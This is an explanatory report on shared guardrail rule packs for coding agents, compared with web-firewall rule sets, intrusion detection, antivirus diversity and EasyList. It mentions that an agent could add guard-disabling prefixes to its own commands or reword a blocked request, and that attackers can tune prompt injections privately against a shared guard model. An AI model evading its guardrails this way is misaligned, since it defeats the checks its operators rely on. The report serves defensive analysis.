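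OpenAgentLock, a firewall for coding agents, has a public registry that distributes rules individually. Each rule has its own directory with a definition, an explanation that includes notes on false positives, and optional tests. An automated check confirms that each contributed rule is formatted correctly, but if the rule has no tests, nothing confirms that it works as described.

The registry's website lists a one-line installation command for each rule, but in May 2026 the command and the signing system it depends on were still on the project's roadmap. The repository had 15 commits and no releases.

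OpenAgentLock also lets users add other registries and merges them all. It keeps each registry's rule names separate, so one registry can't replace another's rule by reusing its name. Users still have to trust each registry they add. If every registry independently had a 1% chance of publishing a poisoned release in a given year, a user of five registries would have a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of receiving at least one.

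A companion project gives coding agents a skill for writing rules. The user describes what to block, and the agent drafts the rule and installs it. The project encourages users to submit rules that have proved useful. The skill makes local rules much easier to write, but it may make them more alike, since many users would be asking the same few language models to think of the cases a rule should cover.

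Some community packs give users even less to check. *Rules of the Claw* is a pack of pattern rules for OpenClaw, distributed through ClawHub, a registry for agent skills. Its listing links to a repository for the source code and changelog, but the address still contains the placeholder `YOUR_ORG`. Users can read the installed rules but cannot follow the link to see who changed them or why. This matters because such registries have also carried malicious skills. Ready-made checks from better-known sources also carry some risk, as the 2026 compromise of Guardrails AI showed.

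Destructive Command Guard has the narrower aim of stopping coding agents from destroying files and unsaved work. It checks each command against safe patterns, then destructive ones, and allows anything that matches neither. According to *destructive_command_guard*, the project's published documentation, users can switch its rule packs on and off by category. There are at least 49 packs, but the documentation lists only the core ones, for the file system and the version-control program Git, as on by default.

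Destructive Command Guard checks safe patterns first, so it can block forced deletion in general and still let agents clear temporary directories. Claude Code's order does not allow such narrow exceptions to broad blocks. The exceptions make the tool less annoying to use, but any command that matched an overly broad one would bypass every destructive pattern. Even a sensible exception can be wrong for a particular user, such as someone who keeps the only copy of a draft in a temporary directory.

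Project CodeGuard, to which Cisco contributes, shares rules written as prose rather than patterns. They explain how to write secure code, on subjects such as cryptography and the handling of untrusted input. The project writes each rule once and converts it into the formats used by Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Codex and Claude Code. It had 408 stars and no pull requests in the previous 30 days, according to an undated listing on SourcePulse, a directory of open-source projects. CodeGuard's rules are advice to the model, so they are not guardrails in the sense used here. They could still create a monoculture across competing products, because a topic missing from the original would be missing from all five versions.

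Apache Magpie's *agent-guard* also serves many products from one source, but it enforces its rules in code. A single Python program makes the decisions for ten agent tools, with a small adapter for each. Magpie's developers argue that an agent will follow a written instruction most of the time, which is good enough for matters of style but not when a single slip could publish the details of a security flaw before the fix is ready.

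Magpie's guards closely check a short list of actions, mostly in Git and GitHub, and let most other commands through. They also check commands launched through wrapper programs, and they block any line that mentions Git if they can't determine what it would run. If the guard program itself is missing, most of the adapters let commands through unchecked, so Magpie tells users of one agent tool to test it with a command that should be blocked.

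Projects also differ in who can switch the guard off. Destructive Command Guard documents a prefix that disables all protection for one command. Magpie accepts similar prefixes for individual guards, but reads its master switch only from the settings of whoever launched the agent. An agent writes its own commands, so it might add these prefixes itself, but it cannot change Magpie's master switch that way.

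### Why a pattern list has gaps

Suppose a team lets an agent arrange meetings and wants to keep weekends free. The team installs a rule that blocks any invitation containing "Saturday", "Sunday" or "weekend". The agent then proposes a meeting on 6 June 2026, which is a Saturday. The invitation contains none of the blocked words, so it goes out.

The meeting rule needs to look the date up in a calendar, because longer lists of words will never cover every way to write a date. The maintainer could add abbreviations and then other languages, and each addition would help a little. Cisco's pack has grown in this way, and now has four rules for a single Amazon cloud address, one each for the usual, hexadecimal, decimal and octal notations.

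In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which policies a guardrail can enforce perfectly, meaning that it stops every violation and never blocks an acceptable action. The guardrail has to decide before each action, without knowing what the agent will do next, and it cannot undo an action it has allowed. Ray proves that such a guardrail can enforce a policy perfectly only if every violation becomes certain at a specific step and the guardrail can recognise that step from the actions so far and the facts available to it.

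A daily limit on payments to each recipient meets this condition, because the guardrail can keep a running total and block any payment that would exceed the limit. The rule "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" does not, because nobody can know whether the confirmation will come when the agent proposes the payment. A ban on emailing personal data to strangers is difficult because, although the guardrail can check the recipient against a list, only a fallible judge can decide whether a paragraph contains personal data.

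The payment limit also shows why checking each command separately isn't enough. Ten payments may each fall under the limit while their total far exceeds it. In October 2026 Cisco released Quarry (Townsend, 2026, *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*), a rule language for attacks of this kind, in which every step looks harmless. According to Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*, Quarry analyses whole sessions and is inspired by Snort and YARA, established systems of shared rules for detecting network intrusions and malware. Quarry's rules can cover sequences of commands, but someone still has to describe each harmful sequence in advance, so it can miss those nobody has described.

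### Rule files that help whatever they contain

*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that users can recognise a good community rule file by its results. The researchers collected 679 files of written instructions for coding agents from GitHub, containing 25,532 rules, and ran Claude Code more than 5,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs.

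On a subset of tasks that separated better setups from worse ones, expert-curated rules and randomly chosen rules both raised the success rate by 13.8 percentage points. Shuffled files and files written for a different kind of project also did as well as curated ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a rule file primes the agent to work more carefully, regardless of its content.

The rules that helped on their own were all prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", while those that did harm were all positive instructions, such as "follow code style". The study also found that success rates stayed stable with anywhere from 0 to 50 rules. That is hard to reconcile with a gain of 13.8 points from having a rule file at all, unless the two results come from different sets of tasks.

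The study measured whether agents fixed the bugs, not whether they behaved safely. Tasks that give agents no reason to upload passwords can't test whether a rule against uploading them is useful. Despite the study's title, its rules were also written instructions, which the agent could ignore. The content of an enforced rule matters, since a random pattern would block random commands.

The finding weakens one argument for sharing rule packs, which is that packs become popular because they work. A developer who installs a rule file and sees the agent fix more bugs will naturally credit the rules and may recommend them to others. If almost any file produces the same improvement, these recommendations are weak evidence that the rules are good, and even weaker evidence that they are safe.

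### An open guard model on unfamiliar attacks

A guard model can recognise harmful text that no rule author listed, but it depends on having learned from similar cases. Ray reports that Llama Guard 3, Meta's open model for classifying unsafe prompts and responses, missed 15% of a curated set of violations and 46% of prompt injections aimed at agents. It wrongly blocked almost the same share of harmless items in both cases, 9% and 10%.

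One likely reason is that a prompt injection may not look offensive or dangerous. It can be a polite request to forward a file, harmful only because it comes from a web page and not from the user. A model given only the text, without its source, is missing the most important information for detecting the attack.

Because the false-block rate stays steady, a team that moved Llama Guard 3 from a chatbot to an agent would get about as many complaints about blocked work as before. That would make it hard to notice that the share of attacks getting through had tripled. A 10% false-block rate is also too high for routine use on every action. An agent that took 200 harmless actions would have about 20 of them blocked. At the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured for auto mode, about one would be blocked, though the two figures come from different tests.

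Users can adjust the threshold at which a guard model blocks. The standard method is to run the model on example violations and set the threshold so that it misses no more than, say, 5% of them. With a suitable margin for sample size, this guarantees the same limit on the average miss rate for future violations that resemble the examples. Ray points out that sometimes only a threshold that blocks everything meets the target, and that the guarantee does not hold when an attacker changes the text the model sees. A threshold chosen on the curated violations would therefore not guarantee any miss rate for injections.

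Ray also derives a limit on what any threshold or combination of models can achieve. Let *I* be the information a guardrail has before it decides, and let *R*(*β*, *I*) be the lowest possible rate of false blocks when the guardrail misses at most a share *β* of violations. No combination of guardrails that all use *I* can do better than *R*(*β*, *I*). If *I*′ includes everything in *I* and more, then

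*R*(*β*, *I*′) ≤ *R*(*β*, *I*).

A second model that reads the same text may correct some of the first model's mistakes, but the two together cannot pass this limit. Additional facts, such as who wrote a message, can lower the limit. This supports Anthropic's decision to respond to Apollo's attacks mainly by giving its classifier more context.

The limit applies to a fixed set of proposed actions. Once a guardrail starts blocking, the agent may try something else, so a test on recorded actions cannot fully predict how the guardrail will perform in use. For example, the agent may reword a blocked request, and the guardrail may miss the new version.

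The average miss rate is only part of the risk for users of a shared model. As with a public rule pack, an attacker can test injections on Llama Guard 3 in private, and two installations with the same weights and threshold will normally classify a text the same way. Teams that choose their own thresholds will get somewhat different results, but their installations still rank texts by danger in the same order, so an injection that the model scores as harmless will get past nearly all of them.

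## Firewall and intrusion-detection rules, and whether a second set helps

Websites have relied on shared pattern rules for more than a decade, so there is better evidence about these rules than about the new packs for coding agents. The best-known set is the Core Rule Set (CRS) from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. The *CRS Documentation* describes it as a free, open-source collection of rules for web application firewalls, which inspect requests to a website before the site acts on them. CRS runs on open-source firewalls such as ModSecurity. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023) lists Google Cloud Armor, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare among the commercial services that use it.

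The number of attacks CRS stops depends heavily on settings that the project or a vendor chose for everyone. Adding a second, different rule set usually helps, but much less than you would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

### How matches add up to a decision

In most agent guardrails, a single match can decide the outcome and the order of the rules may matter, whereas a match in CRS only adds points to the request's score. According to OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, a critical rule adds 5 points, an error rule 4, a warning 3 and a notice 2. The firewall blocks the request if the total is 5 or more after all the request rules have run.

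Suppose an old program sends a search to an online shop and formats one header slightly wrong. A notice rule matches, the score is 2, and the request goes through. The next request has the same faulty header, but its search text includes a command that the shop's database might run, an attack called SQL injection. A critical rule also matches, so this request scores 7 and the firewall blocks it.

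With a threshold of 10, the second request would also have gone through. Some attacks can never score more than 5 because only one rule covers them, so any higher threshold lets them through. The CRS project therefore tells users to keep the threshold at 5, except for temporary increases while they deal with false alarms.

Some vendors set different thresholds. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, uses a default of 40, and its most sensitive preset is 25. Each critical rule a request matches adds five points, so it would have to match eight before the default setting blocked it. CRS has over 50 rules for SQL injection, so an attack of that kind can score 15, 20 or more, but 20 is only half of Cloudflare's default. OWASP CRS names Cloudflare in its documentation and calls such a high default "not a proper implementation of CRS".

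Cloudflare has a practical reason for caution. It warns that file uploads may trigger the block at a threshold of 25. Still, a customer who knows only that a firewall "includes CRS" knows little about what it stops. The customer also needs to know the threshold, just as a DefenseClaw user needs to know both the pack and the threshold.

### What a higher paranoia level costs

The second important setting is the paranoia level, which determines how many rules run. Each of the four levels includes all the rules of the levels below it. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* recommends level 1, the default, for any public web server, because its rules should rarely raise false alarms. Level 2 is for sites with real user data, level 3 is for sites that need the kind of security used in online banking, and level 4 is for an organisation's most valuable assets.

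At a fixed threshold, a higher level catches at least as many attacks, because extra rules can only add points. They also add points to harmless requests, and according to netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, a fresh installation at the higher levels can produce thousands of false alarms. Thomas-Reynolds and Butakov describe a 2018 study in which more attacks got past level 1 than past the higher levels, but legitimate users could not register on the test website at level 4.

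In *ModSec-Learn*, Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024) compared the levels at the same false-alarm rate. They ran 5,000 SQL injection attacks and 5,000 harmless queries through CRS 4.0.0, adjusting the threshold at each level until the firewall flagged 1% of the harmless queries.

| Paranoia level | SQL injection rules in use | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 92.50% |
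| 2 | 51 | 75.45% |
| 3 | 58 | 68.55% |
| 4 | 60 | 68.55% |

The higher levels did worse because their extra rules matched so many harmless queries that the threshold had to go up, and the higher threshold let attacks through. An operator who moves to level 2 without silencing any false alarms may therefore get a worse firewall than the default.

Scano and colleagues then kept the rules but replaced the hand-set points with weights that a statistical model learned from 40,000 labelled examples. With all 60 rules available, one such model caught 99.35% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate, while giving 18 of the rules no weight. The extra rules contained useful information that was lost under the hand-set points. The learned weights would probably do worse on another site, because the training and test examples came from the same sources.

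At level 1, learning new weights changed nothing, and every model caught exactly 92.50% of attacks. This suggests that the remaining attacks either matched none of the 20 rules or matched them only in ways that harmless queries did too. The result is an instance of the limit Ray derived for guardrails, which is that better use of the same facts cannot make up for missing ones.

*Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) reports a somewhat higher miss rate for the default. In its test, a commercial attack tool sent 901 SQL injection inputs to a deliberately vulnerable practice website behind ModSecurity with CRS at level 1, and the firewall missed 109 of them (12.1%). The test used one tool and one website, so it does not give a general miss rate, but the result is consistent with Scano and colleagues' finding that roughly one SQL injection attack in ten gets past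 the default.

The default matters more because certain vendors that build CRS into their products don't let customers change the level. The project can also change which rules the default level includes. According to OWASP CRS's *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 Part 4 Scoring* (2026), version 4 moved a significant number of rules to higher levels, so a site that stays at level 1 may stop detecting attacks it detected before. Most sites probably benefit, since false alarms can lead an operator to turn the whole firewall off. But, as with Claude Code's changed rule on `git push`, upgrading changes users' protection even if they keep the same settings.

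CRS lets an operator test the stricter level 2 rules while only level 1 rules count towards blocking a request. The log shows which harmless requests level 2 would have blocked, so the operator can write exceptions for them before enforcing the stricter rules. DefenseClaw's observe mode is cruder because it stops enforcing the old rules while the user tests the new ones.

### A flaw in every installation

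In January 2026 the CRS team disclosed a flaw in a rule that runs at the default level. The rule was supposed to check how every part of a request encodes its text, because unusual encodings can hide an attack from other rules, but it did not check them all. The flaw broke the trust assumption that a rule which runs without error has inspected the whole request.

According to OWASP CRS's *CVE-2026-21876 Critical Multipart Charset Bypass Fixed in CRS 4.22.0 and 3.3.8* (2026), the flaw affected all supported versions, up to 4.21.0, and had existed since the team introduced the rule. The team rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. A successful attack would also have needed a weakness in the website behind the firewall.

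Running a different firewall program gave no protection because the error was in the rule's logic. It had the same effect on both current generations of ModSecurity and on Coraza, a separate firewall that uses the same rules. Likewise, an error in the shared program behind Apache Magpie's *agent-guard* would affect every agent tool a company used it with.

An outside researcher reported the flaw on 2 January, two volunteers wrote and tested a fix over the next three days, and the team released it with the disclosure on 6 January. The team also searched the other rules for the same error, found none, and began adding a check to its development tools so that nobody could reintroduce it. If a thousand organisations had each written their own version of this rule, some would probably have made the same mistake, and few would have had an outsider looking for it.

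The fix took longer to reach people who had CRS inside another product. Progress Software's firewall for its file-transfer system MOVEit and its traffic-management product LoadMaster both contain CRS. Progress's *Security Updates* (2026), which lists the LoadMaster fix, is dated 21 April, 105 days after the CRS release. Working demonstrations of the attack were already public when Help Net Security's *Progress Software fixes sneaky WAF bypass vulnerability (CVE-2026-21876)* reported on the Progress updates, but Progress knew of no attacks on its customers.

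The delay shows that *f*, the share of deployments that are harmed before a fix arrives, depends on every link between the upstream source and the user. Attackers and direct users can act on a disclosure the same day, but users of a bundled copy have to wait for their vendor.

In July the team fixed two more high-severity flaws, which according to OWASP CRS had affected all previous releases. OWASP CRS's *CRS versions 4.28.0, 4.25.1 LTS, and 3.3.10 released* (2026) describes the fix for one of them. It is active by default on the long-term support versions, but operators can switch it off temporarily if it disrupts their site. Cloudflare's outages show why that option is a sensible precaution for a rule change that goes to everyone. The switch failed on older copies of one firewall program, so their users had to update that program as well.

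All of this depends on a small community project. The OWASP CRS team said in *Announcing CRS 4 LTS Release Timeline* (2025) that it would go ahead with long-term support despite difficulty finding sponsors.

### What organisations write for themselves

Traditional network firewalls are a case where every organisation writes its own rules. The rules determine which computers may connect to which others, and no shared pack can supply them because they depend on the organisation's own network.

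Avishai Wool's *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004) checked 37 corporate rule sets against well-established security guidelines. Violations were common, including rules that admitted far more kinds of traffic than the organisation was likely to need, and more complex rule sets tended to have more errors. Wool's *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010) examined 84 firewalls from two manufacturers and found that the rule sets were still poor and that complexity still went together with errors. In the first study, rule sets on newer versions of the firewall software had seemed to have fewer errors, but that pattern did not hold in the second.

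Neither sample was random, and neither study compared home-made rules with shared ones, so the studies don't show that a shared pack would have done better. They do show that professional administrators with a strong reason to be careful often write rules that are too broad, as did the Claude Code users who allowed every Python command.

The two kinds of firewall also suggest dividing rules into a shared set and a local one. Everyone needs protection from SQL injection, and a shared rule can describe it. Whether the accounts server may connect to the printer depends on the local network. Agent guardrails need both kinds of rule. A shared pack can recognise a command that formats a disk, but only the user knows which storage buckets the agent should be able to write to. If Wool's findings also apply to agent guardrails, users should keep their local rule sets short.

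### Adding a second rule set

The usual remedy for gaps in one rule set is to add another from a different source. There is good evidence that rule sets from different sources differ, but it provides little information about false alarms.

In *Dynamical Analysis of Diversity in Rule-Based Open Source Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), Hafizul Asad and Ilir Gashi compared Snort and Suricata, two open-source systems that watch network traffic and raise an alert when it matches a rule. They collected three standard Snort configurations and one for Suricata over five months in 2017, compared the rules and lists of blocked internet addresses, and ran both systems on real traffic from the same period. The rules, address lists and alerts all differed substantially between the two systems.

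Running both Snort and Suricata may improve detection when their alerts differ, but the difference alone does not prove an improvement. Real traffic is not labeled as malicious or benign, so an alert from Snort alone may be an attack that Suricata missed or a false alarm that Suricata avoided.

Studies of antivirus software avoid this problem because they start from known malware. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-the-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (2009), Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues submitted 1,599 malicious programs, which decoy computers had collected over 178 days, to each of 32 antivirus engines. Pairs of engines did significantly better than single engines when an alarm from either one counted as a detection. A 2011 follow-up by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues looked at larger groups of engines, and at how a second engine can shorten the time it takes to detect a new malicious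 program.

These studies measured the benefit of a second engine but not its main drawback, false alarms on harmless files, because they tested only malware.

### The same mistake in separate programs

Two rule sets may differ in most of their rules and still miss the same attacks. The classic evidence that people working separately can make the same mistakes is a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program to the same specification for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. When tested on a million random inputs, the programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

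Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same entry test of 200 cases. If these programs had failed independently, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 115 of the million inputs, but they did so on 429.

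Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. Different agents, writing in different programming languages, made this mistake. Some other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification.

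Ron and colleagues also tested whether redundancy helps despite the correlation. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group decide by majority. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed.

The source of that gain can be inferred from the published totals. They fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs share the same 419 failures and two others share ten different ones. This pattern would produce 429 coincident failures and 5,452 failing groups, which exactly match the study's numbers. One of the 18 also failed on about 10,000 inputs that no other program got wrong. In this table, 387 and 131 come from the study, and the other figures are derived from the pattern.

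| Average failures per million inputs | All 48 programs | Without the worst program |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 387 | 173 |
| Majority of three | 131 | 123 |
| Two programs, both wrong | 57 | 53 |

One bad program caused more than half of the failures in the single-program average, and majority voting is very good at removing errors that only one member of a group makes. Without that program, voting reduces failures by less than a third. Voting cannot remove the circle mistake from any group in which two members make it.

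The last row is closest to two guardrails in series, where an attack succeeds only if both miss it. Adding a second program cuts failures by a factor of about seven, or three without the worst program. That is a real gain, but far smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently. The 115 coincidences expected if failures were independent, spread over the 1,128 possible pairs, average about 0.1 per pair, while the actual average was 57. Comparing 429 with 115 makes the correlation look much weaker, because it counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or 18 do.

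The average also combines two extremes. In this pattern, about one pair in seven shares all 419 failures, and nearly all the other pairs share none. Two programs picked at random would usually give excellent protection, but occasionally the second would add almost nothing, and only testing the pair on hard cases would show which. Choosing a different agent or programming language did not guarantee a benefit.

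The experiment used only one specification, which is old enough that the models may have been trained on discussions of it. The inputs were also random, whereas an attacker would look for the 419 that work. Rule-pack writers do not work from a common specification, so the gaps in their packs might be more varied.

### What correlation leaves of a second layer

The covariance formula that Ghanem uses can show how quickly the gain shrinks. If two guardrails each miss a share *p* of harmful actions, and the correlation between their misses is *c*, then both miss a share

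*p*² + *c* · *p*(1 − *p*).

The table applies this to 10,000 harmful actions. A single guardrail would miss 1,000 of them in the middle column and 100 in the right-hand one.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 190 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 370 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 550 | 51 |
| 1 (identical) | 1,000 | 100 |

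Even at a correlation of 0.5, the second guardrail stops nearly half of what the first one missed. Correlation mainly undermines claims of near-perfect protection, because assuming independence is most misleading when each guardrail rarely misses. If two guardrails each miss 1%, a correlation of only 0.1 produces eleven times as many joint misses as independence predicts. If each misses 10%, the same correlation produces slightly less than twice as many.

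A buyer deciding whether to add a second rule set should test it on attacks the first one missed. Its overall catch rate can greatly overstate how much it adds. In the middle column, with a correlation of 0.5, a guardrail that catches 90% of all harmful actions catches only 45% of those the first one missed.

Changing the method is probably the best way to lower the correlation. Littlewood and Miller, whose work Ghanem discusses, showed in 1989 that two deliberately different methods can in principle fail together less often than if their failures were independent, provided each is strong where the other is weak. Ghanem makes the more modest claim that combining a language model with deterministic checks, such as fixed-rule code analysis, can restore independence for the kinds of fault those checks cover. By this reasoning, a model-based classifier backed by a sandbox should have fewer shared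 gaps than two classifiers from different vendors.

False alarms also add up when either guardrail can block an action. If each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, together they block between 1% and 2%, reaching 2% if they never block the same harmless action. In a hypothetical case with a million actions, 100 of them harmful, a first guardrail that misses 10% of harmful actions would let ten through. If a second guardrail had the same miss rate, and its misses had a correlation of 0.3 with the first's, it would stop about six of those ten. It would also block up to 10,000 more harmless actions, or up to about 1,600 for each additional harmful action stopped.

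That many false blocks might be acceptable if each of the six extra actions caught would have destroyed a production database, but most users would switch such a guardrail off. The number of false blocks is proportional to the number of harmless actions the second guardrail examines. If a team could confine the guardrail to the 1% of actions that can do serious damage, and all 100 harmful actions were among them, it would make about 16 false blocks per extra catch.

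## EasyList: a filter list kept by a few people for millions of users

An ad blocker runs in the browser and uses a filter list to determine which parts of a page to block. Most popular ad blockers use the same list, EasyList, by default, and a handful of people make most of the changes to it.

EasyList's public history shows that as this shared default aged, editors added rules much faster than they removed them, and wrongful blocks lasted mainly because nobody reported them. In 2019, a flaw in several ad blockers also showed that the harm from a list that has been tampered with depends on what the ad blocker allows its rules to do.

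### How the list reaches users, and how a rule gets in

To show a web page, a browser sends many requests for text, images, scripts and ads. The ad blocker checks the address of each request against its rules. Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2020), in *Who Filters the Filters*, counted 71,217 rules in EasyList in February 2019. About 47% were network rules, which stop the browser from fetching a matching address. Another 44% were element rules, which hide part of a page after the browser has fetched it. The remaining 9% were exceptions, which allow requests that a network rule would block.

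Rick Petnel started EasyList in 2005. Most of its users never chose it, because Adblock Plus, AdBlock and uBlock Origin turn it on by default. *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* (Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 173 million active devices used it in the first week of January 2019. AdGuard's own list is based on EasyList, and Google's Chrome browser uses patterns derived from it to block ads on sites that break an industry standard. *RegTrack* (2026) still describes EasyList as the primary list for AdBlock, AdGuard and uBlock Origin. Someone who switches from one ad blocker to another may therefore keep most of the same gaps in filtering.

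A user who sees an unblocked ad or a broken page can report it through a forum, the project's code repository or the ad blocker itself. An editor decides whether to change the list. The forum had more than 6,000 registered members when Snyder and colleagues studied it, but five people had made about 77% of the project's 93,858 commits (recorded changes). The median gap between commits was just over an hour. Ad blockers originally fetched a new copy of the list every four days, and Adblock Plus later moved to daily updates.

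Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) point out in *Agentic AI* that anyone who disagrees with the editors can copy the list and maintain a separate version. That gives dissatisfied users an alternative, but most people don't know which list they have.

### How long mistakes last

Alrizah and colleagues used archived web pages to reproduce 570 cases in which EasyList had blocked something legitimate. More than half of these errors lasted over a month before anyone reported them. Once a report arrived, the editors took about two days on average to publish a fix.

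The editors' own rules caused about two-thirds of the errors, often because a rule was too broad. In the other third, a website had started using a name or address that matched an existing rule. A rule can therefore start causing errors years after an editor wrote it, without anyone changing it.

These figures leave out errors that went unnoticed or unreported. The researchers could not measure how long missed ads went unreported. After a report, a missed ad took about six days to fix, three times as long as a wrongful block. Of nearly 18,000 forum reports about missed ads, 29% received no reply. Of the reports that editors rejected, many lacked basic details, and about 8% came from people whose computers were infected with software that inserted ads.

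The harm from a wrongful block therefore depends mainly on how soon someone complains. Cutting the editors' two days to one would make little difference to an error that had already lasted a month. Misses may be a harder problem for agent guardrails than for EasyList, because users can see an ad that gets through but may never notice that an agent has copied a password file to the wrong place.

### Rules that accumulate

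Snyder and colleagues counted 124,615 rules added to EasyList over nine years and 52,146 removed, or about 2.4 additions for every removal. Alrizah and colleagues counted far more changes, 534,020 additions and 448,479 removals, probably because they compared individual versions of the list, while Snyder and colleagues compared one day's list with the next. Both studies found that the list had grown to more than 70,000 rules.

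Half of the rules that editors removed had been in the list for more than 3.8 years. That figure excludes the rules still in the list, so it doesn't measure how long a typical rule will last.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found a similar imbalance in shared rules for detecting attacks. Maintainers added 5.4 exclusions (cases in which a rule doesn't raise an alert) for every one they withdrew. The paper explains that "only addition has an owner." This also fits EasyList, because people annoyed by a missing rule ask for it, but hardly anyone asks an editor to delete a rule that does nothing.

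Extra rules still take up limited space and processing time. When Snyder and colleagues did their study, iPhones limited an ad blocker to 50,000 rules. EasyList's network rules alone took up about 40,000, leaving little room for the additional lists people need for websites in other languages. An iPhone X took 7.4 seconds to process a list of 40,000 rules, compared with a quarter of a second for 1,000.

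### Why an unused rule need not be stale

To find out which rules did anything, Snyder and colleagues visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days in 2018. Half were the world's 5,000 most popular sites, and the rest were a random sample of less popular ones. They recorded every request and checked it against that day's EasyList, leaving out element rules, which don't affect privacy. They found that 90.16% of the network and exception rules never matched a request.

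Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, cite this result as evidence that filter lists accumulate stale entries. But the crawl could not distinguish a stale rule from one whose target it never encountered. It visited each site's home page and up to three linked pages, without logging in. All visits came from Amazon's servers in one part of the United States, and some sites treat such visitors differently. For example, a working rule for an ad on a Canadian hobby forum might never have matched during the crawl.

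The crawl's 90% figure is very weak evidence of how many old rules are stale, because the crawl also missed most of the new ones. Editors added 2,202 network and exception rules during the 74 days. Few of these can have been stale, since editors had just written them, yet only 9.45% matched anything, compared with 9.84% of older rules. The new rules had less time to match, but even if the full period had doubled the share that matched, about four-fifths would still have gone unused.

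Some of the unused rules are almost certainly stale. By January 2019 the editors had added 8,541 domains belonging to one ad network, PopAds, and removed only 38. Alrizah and colleagues found that about half of the ad servers they tracked lost their traffic within three days of entering the list, often because the network was generating new addresses at random. To find the stale rules, an editor would have to check whether each address still exists.

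Snyder and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the delay rare rules add without deleting them. The ad blocker checks the common rules before it sends a request, then checks the rest in the background. If a rare rule matches, it joins the common set and blocks the address from then on. In a test on the same 10,000 sites, this cut the average delay by 62.5% and let through 138 requests that the full list would have blocked. It also moved 186 rare rules into the common set, which is further evidence that rare rules can be useful.

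Pruning rules by counting matches works for ad filters because loading one unwanted ad does little harm. Maintainers of agent guardrails should not prune this way, because a rule's first match might be the command that deletes a database. A rule against formatting a disk may go unused for years and still be the most valuable one in the pack.

Stale exceptions deserve more attention than stale blocks, because they can let something harmful through. In November 2010, EasyList's editors made an exception for a video site. The site's domain lapsed in May 2016, and another website then used it to deliver ads. The exception let those ads through until the editors noticed in January 2017. An agent guardrail that permits downloads from a named domain or package carries the same risk, because someone else can take over the name.

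### A high catch rate that depends on a few patterns

EasyList's companion, EasyPrivacy, blocks trackers, which record what people do online. For years, a single rule for Google Analytics' address could block the service on every website that used it. Some websites now send the same data to their own address, and their server forwards it to Google. The browser no longer contacts Google directly, so the old rule doesn't match these requests.

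In *SST-GUARD*, Jazlan, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues (2026) built a detector for this arrangement and found it on 6,314 of the 150,000 most popular websites. The detector looks for the kinds of values Google Analytics has to collect, whatever name or address the website gives them. EasyPrivacy blocked 37,585 of the 40,199 requests the researchers identified, or 93.5%.

That is an impressive result for a volunteer list, but it depends largely on websites keeping Google's default settings. Three kinds of pattern produced about nine-tenths of the blocks. The largest group, with 26,533 matches, detects the path that Google's software uses by default, and the others detect Google's standard parameters. 166 websites had changed enough of these settings that EasyPrivacy blocked none of their requests.

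The 93.5% is probably too high as an estimate for all such tracking. On 223 websites the requests were encoded in a way that hid their contents, and the researchers' request detector recognised only seven of those sites. They found most of the others from data stored in the browser. The 40,199 therefore probably excludes most of the encoded requests, which EasyPrivacy is least likely to catch.

A pattern rule for agents can likewise do well in a test and still miss commands written in an unusual form. If Google chose a new default path, the rules behind 70% of EasyPrivacy's blocks could also suddenly stop working on every site that adopted the new path, except where another rule matched the same request. A team testing a rule pack should therefore record both how many attacks it blocked and how many different rules blocked them.

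The episode also suggests a practical division of labour, in which a detector finds the gaps in a list and people write the rules. *SoK* (Rieder, Raschke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed decades of research on automatic tracker detectors, which their inventors often propose as replacements for hand-written lists. After Jazlan and colleagues reported the gaps the detector had found, EasyPrivacy's maintainers added 26 rules for the most common custom names and paths, and these reached millions of users who will never install the detector.

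### When a rule could do more than block

In July 2018 Adblock Plus added a filter-list option called `$rewrite`. Until then a network rule could only block a request or let it through. `$rewrite` let a rule send the request to a different address. The company wanted to give filter-list authors more control over ads that play before a video. AdBlock and uBlock added the option a day later. AdBlock owned uBlock, which is separate from uBlock Origin.

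Adblock Plus had discussed the security risks and added restrictions, such as preventing rules from redirecting requests for scripts. But some websites fetch code through other kinds of request and then run it. Armin Sebastian's *Adblock Plus filter lists may execute arbitrary code in web pages* (2019) showed that on such sites, under certain conditions, a filter-list maintainer could make the page run code they had chosen. NVD's *CVE-2019-11593 Detail* (2019), the US government's record of the flaw, gives the same description. Gmail was among the affected sites, and code that runs inside a page can generally read and do whatever the page can.

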